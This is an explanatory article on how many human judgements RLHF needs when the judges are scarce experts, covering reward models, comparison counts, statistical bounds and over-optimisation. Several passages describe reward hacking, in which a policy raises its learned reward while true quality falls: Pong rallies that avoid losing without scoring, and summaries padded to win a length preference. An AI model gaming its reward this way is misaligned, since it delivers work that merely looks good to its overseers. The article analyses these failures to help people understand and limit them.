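# Training AI on human feedback when the human is a scarce expert: how many answers it takes and what they cost

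## How does a system learn from human feedback, and what counts as one interaction?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers use it where they can recognise good behaviour, such as a helpful answer or a clean backflip by a simulated robot, but cannot write a formula that measures it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the central method for fine-tuning the large language models behind chatbots.

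The method takes up human time. A simulated robot may need several hundred judgements and a chatbot far more. For many tasks, a company can buy these judgements from contractors who have read a short set of instructions. But only a trained person can tell whether a security alert points to a real intrusion, or whether a research plan is any good, and such people have little time to spare. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) considers the case where experts can give high-quality judgements, but only on a small number of outputs. How much a system can learn from those few judgements depends on how the training procedure uses each one.

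### Reinforcement learning, and the reward nobody can write down

In reinforcement learning, a program acts in some environment, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. The rule it uses to choose an action in each situation is called the policy, and training means changing the policy. In a video game, the situation is the screen, the actions are joystick moves, and the reward is the points scored. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) applies the same terms to language models, where the prompt is the situation, the response is the action, and the reward is a score for the response.

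Most useful work has no built-in score like a game's points counter. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which set the pattern for later RLHF, gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. An engineer would need to compute the reward from the robot's sensors, and a rough approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Christiano and colleagues considered it "prohibitively expensive" to have a person reward every action, because reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so they asked a person about a small sample of the behaviour and trained a second model to predict the person's verdict on the rest.

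### Three steps: judgements, reward model, policy

Casper and colleagues divide RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimising the policy against that model. Developers usually repeat these steps several times or run them all at once.

Developers collect human feedback mostly by asking people to compare outputs. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, a person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equal, or declined to compare them (the researchers discarded the pairs that people declined to compare). With a language model, the person compares two responses to the same prompt. People find it easier to compare answers consistently than to give them consistent absolute scores, and easier to spot the better of two answers than to write a good one. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a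 chapter of an online book on RLHF, describes interfaces that let annotators mark how strongly they prefer an answer on an eight-point scale. Developers then reduce that rating to "A" or "B" before training, which discards the strength of the preference.

The reward model takes an output and returns a number. To fit it, researchers need an assumption that links such numbers to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the rewards of two outputs, then

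$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance that the person prefers A is 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹), which is roughly 1/1.37, or about 73%. With no gap the chance is 50%, and with a gap of 3 it is about 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. For video clips, the reward of a clip is the sum of the rewards of its moments, so a single judgment of a two-second clip has to be divided among all the moments in it.

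The formula uses only the differences between rewards. Liu and colleagues point out that adding 100 to every reward changes no probability, so comparisons can rank outputs without showing that any of them is good. A person who compares two wrong answers and picks the less wrong one still gives a usable label. The formula also doesn't account for mistakes, because when two rewards are very different, it treats the person as almost certain to choose the output with the higher one. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however large the difference.

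In the last step, the policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely. No person takes part in this step, and a reward model trained on a few thousand comparisons can score millions of outputs. The reward model only approximates the person's judgement, so developers usually add a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the model they started with. They also watch for over-optimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while the person's opinion of the outputs gets worse.

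Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, updates the policy from the comparisons without a separate reward model. This saves computing and engineering effort but still requires comparisons, and Liu and colleagues judge that an explicit reward model can be the better choice when data are scarce.

### Three ways of using a person

A feedback interaction, or query, is one occasion when a person judges, compares, corrects or comments on something the system did. The feedback budget is the number of queries, or hours of a person's time, available to a project. A query can be a button press or an hour's investigation, so a count of queries is of little use unless we know what the person did in each one.

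A person can rate a system's actions directly, by watching it and marking its behaviour good or bad as it happens. In *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), nine people trained a program to play the Atari game Bowling this way. Each trainer practised giving feedback for ten minutes and then trained the program for fifteen, giving on the order of 1,000 signals, or about one for every 25 time steps of play. On average, the program outscored its trainers after seven minutes. A neural network learned to predict how the person would rate each possible action, so the program could choose the action with the highest predicted rating even between signals. Because people react late, the software applied each signal to what the program had done 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier. It also reused old signals many times. The researchers had trained the image-processing part of the network beforehand,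 without any human input.

Direct scoring worked in this case because the system needed only a few thousand time steps of play. A person has to watch the system throughout, so the human time required grows with the amount of practice. For a task that takes weeks of simulated experience, someone would have to watch all of it.

**Comparing outputs to train a reward model** is the three-step procedure above. It lets the system practice more without taking more of the person's time. Christiano and colleagues trained a program to drive level with other cars in the game Enduro using about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play, or about one comparison per 3,000 frames. In their other experiments, contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average. The researchers estimate that a learned reward model cuts the number of interactions that need a person by a factor of roughly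 1,000.

**Correcting the cases that the system defers.** A system can do a job itself and defer some cases to a human. *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's networks and investigates alerts from its detection tools. One model gives each alert a priority, from critical down to normal. A second model, the policy, either accepts that priority or defers the alert to an analyst, who confirms or corrects the priority.

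The reward comes from a fixed table, with no comparisons and no learned reward model. Deferring an alert that the first model had misjudged earns from 1 point if the alert was really normal to 9 points if it was critical. Deferring an alert that already had the right priority loses 5 points. Accepting earns 0 whether or not the priority was right, because nobody has checked it. If later rewards are ignored, deferring a possibly critical alert is worthwhile once the chance of an error passes 5 in 14, or about 36%. For an alert that is really normal, the chance has to pass about 83%. The designer's choice of rewards therefore largely determines how often the system consults the analyst. The experiments used stored correct labels in place of an analyst.

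Correction differs from the other two uses because the expert's answer is useful outside training. A corrected alert is also finished work that the analyst might have had to do anyway, while a comparison of two robot clips is useful only for training. The drawback is that the system receives labels only for the cases it defers to the expert. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) analyses the problem this creates. If early results make a language model look more reliable on some type of question than it is, the system accepts the model's answers to those questions, receives no more labels for them, and so never corrects the overestimate. The paper's algorithm avoids this by using a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy, which starts at zero and rises only as expert labels come in. Every deferral also joins a queue, which delays its label and makes the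 next case wait longer, so the algorithm weighs that delay against the expected loss from a wrong answer.

Different kinds of feedback take very different amounts of human time. A Bowling trainer gave a thousand signals in about 15 minutes. A thousand comparisons at three to five seconds each take 50 to 83 minutes. If an analyst needed ten minutes per deferred alert (a figure chosen only for illustration), a thousand corrections would take 167 hours.

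### Feedback before training and feedback during it

Developers can collect all the human judgements before training starts, or keep asking for them during training. Collecting them first suits a busy expert, who could in principle answer everything in a few sittings. But it tends to give worse results, because the policy changes as it learns and soon behaves in ways that no one has judged.

When Christiano and colleagues trained reward models only on queries from the start of the run, performance suffered. In the game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, because the reward model had captured only part of the goal. The resulting rallies repeated the same sequence indefinitely. In their standard set-up, the researchers spread queries over the whole run, and the rate at which a person answered them fell by about half each time the number of elapsed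 time steps doubled.

Language-model developers generally work between these extremes. Lambert describes contracts in which a data supplier delivers comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks, ideally on outputs from the current version of the model, since preferences about another model's answers are less useful. Ye and Benton use a similar cycle with experts. They train against a stand-in for the expert's judgement, stop at the point of over-optimisation, collect fresh feedback on the new outputs, update the stand-in and repeat. The expert answers fewer questions this way, but has to be available again for each round. Deferral requires even more availability, since cases reach the expert for as long as the system is in use, at times that depend on the incoming work.

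### Practice is cheap and answers are not

A learning system uses both practice (frames of a game played, or responses generated) and human answers, and the two are easy to confuse. Feedback efficiency is the performance a system gains per human query, and it can be high even in a system that needs a great deal of practice. Warnell and colleagues report that the method of Christiano and colleagues needs around 10 million time steps in a simulator, while their own needs a few thousand. But in their Bowling experiments a person had to be present for all of those few thousand steps, whereas Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on less than 1% of the interactions.

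Where a simulator exists, it is usually worth having the system practice more so that it needs fewer human answers. The exception is physical work such as robotics, where a simulator may not be available and each trial takes real time.

How much computing is worth spending to reduce human feedback depends on wages. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and, for 5,000 labels, about $36 in labour, based on five hours at the US minimum wage. Because these costs were already close, they concluded that further reductions in feedback would bring diminishing returns. That reasoning holds for the contractors they had in mind, but not when a physician or senior analyst answers the questions. Human time then makes up most of the cost, so it makes sense to spend much more on computing to save a single question.

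### Who counts as an expert

When counting feedback, an expert is someone whose judgement a briefly trained annotator cannot replace. This depends more on the task than on the person's qualifications. The contractors who compared robot clips had a description of one or two sentences, and the Bowling trainers had ten minutes of practice. A professor of robotics would not have counted as an expert in those experiments either, because almost anyone can see whether a robot has fallen over.

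Brief instruction is not enough for harder material. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time, and another in which people overlooked security flaws that an AI coding assistant had introduced. Hiring more annotators of the same kind only partly helps. Scattered, careless mistakes tend to cancel out over many labels, but annotators who all lack the same piece of knowledge will agree on wrong answers, and the reward model will learn their error as if it were the goal.

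Statisticians can add expertise to the Bradley–Terry model by multiplying the reward gap by a number for each annotator, which Liu and colleagues write as β. With a gap of 1, an annotator whose β is 2 picks the better output about 88% of the time, and one whose β is 0.5 does so about 62% of the time. A single number per person is a crude measure because an annotator may be much more reliable on some kinds of prompt than on others. For example, a malware specialist may judge a cloud configuration little better than a careful beginner would. The definition doesn't require experts to be infallible, although Saketos and colleagues assume in their analysis that the expert always answers correctly.

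## How many human judgements have RLHF systems used?

Published counts run from 700 comparisons for a simulated robot in 2017 to more than a million for a chatbot in 2023. The robot figure comes from Christiano and colleagues, and the chatbot figure comes from Meta's *Llama 2* (2023). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, an early model for following general instructions. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), by Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA, documents a dataset that anyone may use. The figure for Anthropic's 2022 dataset is second-hand, from *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026), which used that dataset in an experiment.

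| Year | System or dataset | What people judged | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Simulated robots | Pairs of 1.5-second clips | 700 per task | Christiano and colleagues |
| 2017 | Robot backflip | Pairs of 1.5-second clips | 900 | Christiano and colleagues |
| 2017 | Atari games | Pairs of 1.7-second clips | 5,500 per game | Christiano and colleagues |
| 2020 | Reddit summaries | Pairs of summaries | 64,832 | Stiennon and colleagues |
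| 2022 | InstructGPT | Rankings of 4 to 9 responses | 33,207 prompts | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* |
| 2022 | Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless set | Pairs of responses | 160,800 | *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* |
| 2023 | Llama 2 | Pairs of responses | Over 1 million | *Llama 2* |
| 2025 | HelpSteer3-Preference | Pairs of responses, each judged by 3 to 5 people | 40,476 pairs | Wang and colleagues |

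The unit differs from row to row. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the developers split each ranking into pairs. Four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36, so 33,207 prompts produced between 200,000 and 1.2 million training pairs. These pairs carry less information than the same number of independent comparisons, because ranking A above B and B above C already puts A above C. The 36 pairs from a full ranking of nine responses hold about as much information as 18 or 19 independent yes-or-no answers.

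The HelpSteer3 row, by contrast, undercounts human judgements. Wang and colleagues kept the three judgements that agreed best for each pair, so the 40,476 pairs represent at least 121,000 judgements, not counting the ones they discarded.

### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues trained a system on human comparisons alone in eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Each task and game already had a scoring rule, which they hid from the system and used to check the results. Contractors made 700 comparisons for most of the robot tasks and 5,500 for each game. At three to five seconds per comparison, each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Contractors were also supposed to play each game for five minutes before judging it.

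A person needs a moment to work out what is going on in even a short clip, and beyond a certain length, judging time grows in proportion to the length of the clip. As a compromise, the researchers chose the shortest length at which judging time grew proportionally. On the robot tasks, they found that single frames would have needed many more comparisons than clips to reach the same result.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also tested synthetic labels, for which a program looked up the hidden score and preferred whichever clip had earned more. On the robot tasks, training on 700 synthetic labels nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true score, and training on 1,400 slightly beat it. Real people's answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient, so 700 human answers were as useful as 350 to 700 synthetic ones. On one task,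 with a four-legged robot called Ant, people did clearly better than the program. They had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and that was a more useful hint than the bonus for staying upright in the original scoring rule.

The games were harder. With 3,300 synthetic labels, the system came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on Pong and BeamRider, but it never matched it on Breakout or Space Invaders. On most games, human labels did as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human labels fell short because people made mistakes, contractors working on the same run disagreed, and labels arrived unevenly, which concentrated them in a few stretches of training. On Qbert, the system trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because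 short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, human labels did better than synthetic ones. The game rewards overtaking, which an untrained system rarely manages by chance, but people also gave credit for getting closer to the cars ahead.

These ratios are rough. Each human result comes from one training run, while the synthetic results average five runs for the robots and three for the games. For two of the robot tasks, one of the researchers gave the feedback instead of a contractor. Still, the loss from using real people was moderate on these tasks, which nearly anyone can judge.

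The backflip task had no predefined scoring rule. A one-legged simulated robot learned to flip repeatedly and land upright after 900 comparisons, in less than an hour, and a second robot learned to run on one leg after 800. The 900 comparisons are the paper's best-known number. The researchers who designed the system made both sets of comparisons themselves and judged success by watching the result.

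### Where "hundreds or thousands of interactions" comes from

Jalalvand and colleagues write that they used stored labels in place of a security analyst because RLHF systems typically need "hundreds or thousands of interactions" to learn effectively. They cite Christiano and colleagues in the same sentence as that estimate.

The similar phrase in the 2017 text, "hundreds or thousands of hours of experience", refers to the system's own practice time when a human rewards it directly. The reward model was built to avoid this arrangement. Christiano and colleagues kept the phrase in the conference version.

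An Atari run shows how far apart practice time and human time are. Training lasted 50 million time steps at 15 steps per second, or about 930 hours of play. A person rewarding every action at normal speed would have had to sit through all of it. With a reward model, people spent about five hours. They saw two clips of 25 steps in each of 5,500 comparisons, which is roughly 0.55% of the run if no clip repeats. (The abstract on the conference's website, by Christiano and colleagues, gives a lower figure of about 0.1% for feedback across the experiments.)

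Jalalvand and colleagues may have had in mind another passage in the paper, where Christiano and colleagues say that contractors compared several hundred to several thousand pairs per task. The number would then be right for 2017, but it wouldn't support the conclusion, because Christiano and colleagues offered those counts as evidence that human feedback had become cheap enough to use. The same count is a burden for a security team because of the time each answer takes. At the 1 to 4.5 minutes per alert that Jalalvand and colleagues assume, 700 answers would take between 12 and 53 hours.

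Hundreds to a few thousand comparisons have been enough to teach one simple behaviour in a simulator, while developers of language models have used tens of thousands to over a million. The alert-ranking experiment also used far more than a few thousand judgements, with its simulated analyst answering roughly 26,000 to 28,000 queries over twelve simulated weeks.

### Why the counts differ a thousandfold

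Much of the difference comes from the breadth of the task. The hidden scoring rules for the robots were simple functions of distance, position and speed, and a very small neural network could learn them. A chatbot's reward model has to score answers on almost any subject.

HelpSteer3-Preference's 40,476 pairs are spread across general questions, science, 14 programming languages and 13 human languages, so any one narrow subject has only hundreds of pairs or fewer. Bash, a command-line language, accounts for 1.0% of the 8,857 programming pairs, or about 90. The reward model can, however, apply some of what it learns from other subjects.

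Narrow language tasks also need fewer human judgements. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) compared a system trained on labels collected beforehand with one trained on labels collected throughout training. People preferred the second system's summaries 71% of the time. For continuing a text in a given style, labels collected beforehand worked about as well, possibly because that task required very little data.

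The later counts would presumably have been even higher without pretrained models. The 2017 systems began with random behaviour and an untrained reward model, and a quarter of the robot comparisons were of clips of a robot moving at random. Stiennon and colleagues started from a language model that could already write summaries and added one new output layer to make their reward model, which could therefore reuse what the language model had learned. The larger reward model was trained only on comparisons of Reddit summaries, but its choices between news summaries matched labellers' choices 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as labellers agreed with each other (66.9%).

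Judgements also get harder as the model improves. Meta collected its comparisons in 14 weekly batches, averaging more than 70,000 a week, and kept sampling responses from newer versions of Llama 2. As the model improved, annotators marked a sharply rising share of pairs as "negligibly better" or "unsure", and the reward model learned little from those pairs.

The number of judgements also depends on the kind of feedback, because smaller judgements have to be made more often. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole runs of a robot. Christiano and colleagues used short clips instead, and collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time.

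Judging text takes longer still. Stiennon and colleagues report that their training set of 64,832 comparisons took "thousands of labeler hours". If that means at least 2,000 hours, each comparison took an average of at least 1.85 minutes, and the whole set took at least 400 times as many hours as one Atari game, for about 12 times as many comparisons. Part of that time went on quality control, as the researchers trained their labellers, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept checking the labellers' choices against their own. Labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of the comparisons checked, about as often as the researchers agreed among themselves (73%).

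Comparison counts also leave out other human work. InstructGPT's developers trained the model on about 12,700 prompts with example responses before any ranking took place. The reinforcement learning step used another 31,144 prompts but no new human judgements.

Finally, the counts record how much feedback developers collected, which may be more than they needed. Lambert says that teams often throw out much of the data from early batches because of quality problems, and that some purchased data never reaches the final model. Meta's million comparisons therefore show that a large company found it worthwhile to keep collecting, not that a chatbot needs that many.

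### What developers disclose now

The rows up to 2023 describe models that their developers have long since replaced, and researchers have since learned more about data quality. Wang and colleagues count Anthropic's 2022 set among the first generation of general-purpose preference datasets, which they consider low in quality, partly because the responses came from a limited selection of weak models. Later projects collected each judgement more carefully. HelpSteer2-Preference, released in October 2024, had only 9,125 pairs but required three to five independent judgements for each. Its successor kept that rule and had more than four times as many pairs. It used over 6,400 annotators, an average of only about 20 to 30 judgements each for the pairs that were kept.

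Less is known about commercial models. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined the public documents for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. One of his ten questions was how much preference data the developer had collected. He found that developers mostly explain how annotators give their preferences, but say little about how they select and train those annotators. He also criticises developers for not disclosing their collection of human feedback in recent work. He left out the developer Mistral because its documents hardly discuss the subject.

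Lambert, writing in 2026, knows of no open model whose developer has released all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He names the HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent releases, so the size of HelpSteer3-Preference, from March 2025, is the best current public figure. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of the preference data for the latest models comes from human rather than AI judgements.

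That last gap means that the size of a dataset no longer shows how many human judgements it contains. *RightDiff* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about 55,000 comparisons from a pool of public datasets. Some came from HelpSteer3, which uses preferences from human annotators. Another source creates its pairs by planting bugs in working programs, so the better version is known in advance and no one has to judge the pair. A count of 55,000 comparisons in 2026 could therefore represent far less human work than the same count in 2020.

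The published counts of specialists' judgements are smaller. HelpSteer3-Preference has 4,918 pairs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, judged by people with a relevant degree. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs with four judgements each. Two of the four come from people with a graduate degree in the subject, which makes about 21,000 expert judgements. Both datasets define expertise by qualifications, which doesn't establish that a briefly trained annotator would have answered differently. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to label data in 2025, despite having the strongest language models, and take this as a sign that specialists' judgements remain valuable.

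## Why does it take so many answers?

Even if a specialist studies two outputs for an hour before picking A or B, the reward model learns only from that choice. A written comment could hold far more information, but the standard procedure has no way to use one. RLHF therefore needs many answers to learn anything detailed. It needs still more because the reward model has many things to learn, some cases seldom come up, the policy changes during training, and someone has to check the result.

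### A comparison carries at most one bit

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An answer the system could mostly have predicted contains less information. If output A has a 90% chance of being the better one, even a perfectly reliable answer supplies only 0.47 bits on average.

Suppose an expert has to rank 100 outputs from best to worst. There are 100! possible orders (100 × 99 × 98 and so on down to 1), and each comparison can at best halve the number that remain. Even a perfect expert therefore needs at least log₂(100!) comparisons, or about 525. That is far fewer than the 4,950 possible pairs, because many results follow from others.

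Mistakes reduce what each answer is worth. If a fraction *e* of the answers is wrong at random, one comparison carries at most

$$1 + e\log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

bits. Dividing 525 by this number gives the minimum for an expert who makes mistakes.

| Wrong answers | Bits per comparison, at most | Minimum comparisons to rank 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 525 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 990 |
| 16% | 0.37 | 1,400 |
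| 25% | 0.19 | 2,800 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 18,000 |

An error rate of 16% is realistic for some tasks. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons, as we would expect if each comparison had a right answer and each researcher independently got it wrong 16% of the time.

The minimums in the table are somewhat too low. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) proves that ranking a long list reliably when 10% of answers are wrong takes about 1.2 times the information minimum. The extra comparisons are needed to check neighbours in the ranking often enough to rule out a mistake anywhere in the list. The proof assumes that the system can ask about the same pair repeatedly and that the errors are independent each time, but an expert who overlooks something in a pair will probably overlook it again. Gu and Xu cite earlier work showing that, if the system can ask about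 each pair only once, no method can reliably recover the exact order of a long list.

RLHF rarely needs an exact ranking, because the order of two nearly equal outputs hardly matters. But a reward model also has to score outputs that nobody has compared, so neither 525 nor 2,800 can serve as an estimate of how many comparisons a real project needs.

### Ranking several outputs at once

A labeller can supply more information by ranking several responses together, as InstructGPT's labellers did. Ranking four responses means making three choices: the best of four, the best of the remaining three, and the better of the last two. These choices carry at most 2, 1.58 and 1 bits, for a total of 4.58 bits, which is the base-2 logarithm of the 24 possible orders.

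The six pairs that InstructGPT's developers took from a ranking of four responses carry at most 4.58 bits in total, not 6, because some of the comparisons follow from others. A single mistake can also affect several pairs. If the labeller misses a factual error in one response, that response may be wrongly preferred in all three pairs that include it.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares two ways of learning a reward from rankings. One splits each ranking into pairs, and the other models the whole ranking as the labeller's successive choices, as described above. Both get closer to the right reward as data accumulate, but with large amounts of data, the whole-ranking model gets closer from the same data.

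Ranking mainly saves an expert reading time. Four responses yield at most 2 bits when compared as two separate pairs, and up to 4.58 bits when ranked together. Ranking does take more thought, and Zhu and colleagues cite advice against asking people to compare more than seven options at once.

### Estimating how much better one output is

A reward model has to estimate the size of the gap between two outputs as well as its direction, because reinforcement learning pushes harder towards outputs with much higher scores. Statisticians measure what one answer contributes to such an estimate by its Fisher information. Under the Bradley–Terry model this is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the person prefers A. With *n* independent answers about the same pair, the standard error (the typical size of the mistake in the estimated gap) is about

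$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

For an evenly matched pair, *p* is 0.5 and each answer contributes 0.25, the highest possible value. 400 answers contribute 100 in total, which gives a standard error of 0.1. The true gap probably lies within 0.2 of the estimate, and a gap of 0.2 raises the chance of preferring A from 50% to 55%. Halving the standard error takes 1,600 answers. If the gap is 3, the person picks A about 95% of the time, so each answer contributes only 0.045 and a standard error of 0.1 takes about 2,200 answers.

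An answer about an evenly matched pair reveals the most about the size of the gap between the two outputs, but it takes many such answers to find out which output is better. To be about 95% sure which is better, a developer needs about 20 answers when the gap is 1 and about 1,600 when it is 0.1. This is consistent with Meta's experience with Llama 2, whose reward model learned little from pairs that annotators marked as negligibly different.

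In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) used simulated data to test the effect of wider gaps between scores. They spread the true scores out evenly without changing their order. A model trained on the resulting comparisons ranked outputs more accurately, especially when it had few comparisons to learn from.

### A reward model has many things to learn

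No developer asks 400 questions about every pair. A reward model represents each output as a list of numbers, called features, and learns from the comparisons how much weight to give each one. In the simplest version, a language model supplies the features and the reward is their weighted sum. Because the same weights apply to every output, an answer about one pair helps to score many others. But the reward model has many weights to learn. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for the language model LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3.

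Zhu and colleagues prove how the error depends on *d*, the number of weights, and *n*, the number of answers. They measure the error as the typical mistake in the estimated reward gap, averaged over the pairs that people compared. In its simplest form, their theorem puts this error at no more than

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}$$

with probability at least 1 − *δ*, where *C* is a fixed constant. The theorem assumes that the features are known and don't change during training, that the true reward is exactly a weighted sum of them, and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. It also assumes a limit on how large a reward can be. The quantity *γ* is the Fisher information of an answer when the gap is as large as that limit.

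The theorem doesn't give a value for *C*, so it shows how the number of answers needed grows, but not what that number is for a given project. Standard large-sample statistics give a rough figure for the favourable case where all pairs are close to evenly matched. With one weight to learn, reaching a typical error of 0.1 takes 400 answers, as before. With 4,096 weights, it takes 4,096 times as many, or about 1.6 million. Loosening the target to 0.5 reduces that to about 66,000.

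The factor *γ* can make the requirement much larger. If the largest possible reward rises from 1 to 3, the bound requires 19 times as many answers, and if it rises to 5, about 870 times as many. Part of this increase comes from the method of proof. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) proves a bound for a related setting, and the number of answers in that bound grows with 1/*γ* instead of 1/*γ*². With that growth rate, the same increases in the largest reward would multiply the requirement by about 4 and 30.

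These bounds cover random mistakes but not errors that annotators share. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) considers a system that learns from several sources whose preferences may depart from the true ones. Adding sources reduces the loss from random error, but in the worst case no algorithm can avoid a loss roughly as large as the total departure from the true preferences.

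The Bradley–Terry model can be wrong too. Pukdee and colleagues simulated preferences that followed the model and preferences that didn't. For the preferences that followed it, raising the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072 cut the average error in the predicted chance of a preference from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points. For the others, the same increase cut the error only from 10.2 to 6.6 points, and no number of comparisons would have removed the remaining error.

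### Rare cases need their own answers

A reward model can be accurate on the pairs people compared and still be wrong about cases they seldom saw. Suppose one security alert in 1,000 comes from a particular kind of intrusion. If the system picks alerts at random, it has to ask an expert about roughly 3,000 to have a 95% chance of including at least one such intrusion. Collecting 400 examples would take roughly 400,000 questions. This is one reason to let the system choose which alerts to ask about instead of picking them at random.

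To account for coverage, Zhu and colleagues multiply the error in their bound on the policy's performance by a term that is large when the best policy's outputs have features that rarely appear in the comparisons. They also prove that in the worst case no method can avoid this term, and that doubling it quadruples the number of answers needed.

Poor coverage can also make the system choose badly no matter how much data it has. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible actions in which a policy that picks the action with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has learned from. An action that appears in few comparisons may win them by luck and get the highest estimate. A more cautious method lowers the estimate for any action that is poorly covered, and its loss in the same problem shrinks as answers accumulate. The drawback is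 that the rarely compared action may be the best one, and the system will avoid it until someone supplies more answers.

Pukdee and colleagues describe coverage in terms of connectivity, which is low when the answers leave a lot of ambiguity about which reward function is right. This ambiguity arises when two possible reward functions agree on every pair that people compared but disagree on the cases that matter. For example, if experts compare phishing alerts only with each other, and malware alerts only with each other, their answers don't show whether the worst phishing alert is more serious than the mildest malware alert.

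To see whether this mattered with real data, they trained four reward models from the same language model, each on 10,000 pairs, and tested them on general requests from a dataset called UltraFeedback. The model trained on other UltraFeedback pairs chose correctly 82% of the time, and the one trained on a dataset called SHP, 78%. The two trained on safety-focused datasets, which had the lowest connectivity to the test questions, chose correctly 74% and 75% of the time.

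Higher connectivity did not always bring higher accuracy. SHP had higher connectivity than UltraFeedback but gave lower accuracy, probably because its gaps were smaller. The test labels also came from another reward model instead of people. Still, all four models had the same number of answers, and their accuracy differed by up to eight percentage points because of what the answers were about. A project can therefore spend its expert budget on the wrong questions. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* makes a similar point with upper and lower bounds for a fixed labelling budget. In those bounds, the choice of pairs affects the result through a single measure of the information they contain.

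### Training moves the policy away from what people judged

Even unlimited comparisons would not be enough if they were all collected before training. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) attribute over-optimisation to a shift in the policy's outputs. Developers fit the reward model to outputs from the starting policy. The reward model generally can't reproduce human judgement exactly, so fitting minimises its errors on those outputs, even if its errors on others are larger. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy, which starts to produce outputs that the reward model judges less accurately. A different reward model would fit these new outputs better, but developers can't find it by collecting more comparisons of the old ones.

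Suppose the starting policy writes summaries that are too short. People prefer the longer ones because they leave out fewer facts, so the reward model learns to score longer summaries higher. That works well on the original summaries. But as training continues, the policy writes longer summaries and eventually pads them. The reward model's score keeps rising because none of the comparisons it was trained on included a padded summary.

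Selection makes the problem worse because reinforcement learning favours outputs with high scores, and the highest scores tend to go to outputs that the reward model overrates. If 100 responses are equally good and their scores differ only because of errors with a standard deviation of 1, choosing the highest-scoring response will raise the score by about 2.5 on average without improving the quality.

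How far developers can safely train the policy depends on how many answers they have. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measure the distance between the trained policy and the starting one by a quantity called divergence. In earlier work that they summarise, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that true quality at first rises with the square root of the divergence and then stalls or falls. Aouad and colleagues add the number of comparisons, *M*. In their model, the largest possible improvement grows roughly as

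$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where *K* is the divergence that the developers allow.

The logarithm appears because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* outputs and provide no evidence about any others, so at best the policy can pick the best of those. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of *N* outputs lies about √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations above the average, a distance that grows very slowly with *N*. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let the divergence grow only as fast as the logarithm of *M*. Doubling the number of comparisons then justifies about as much extra training as choosing from twice as many candidate outputs. In their experiments, which used a large reward model in place of people, the improvement followed this pattern closely.

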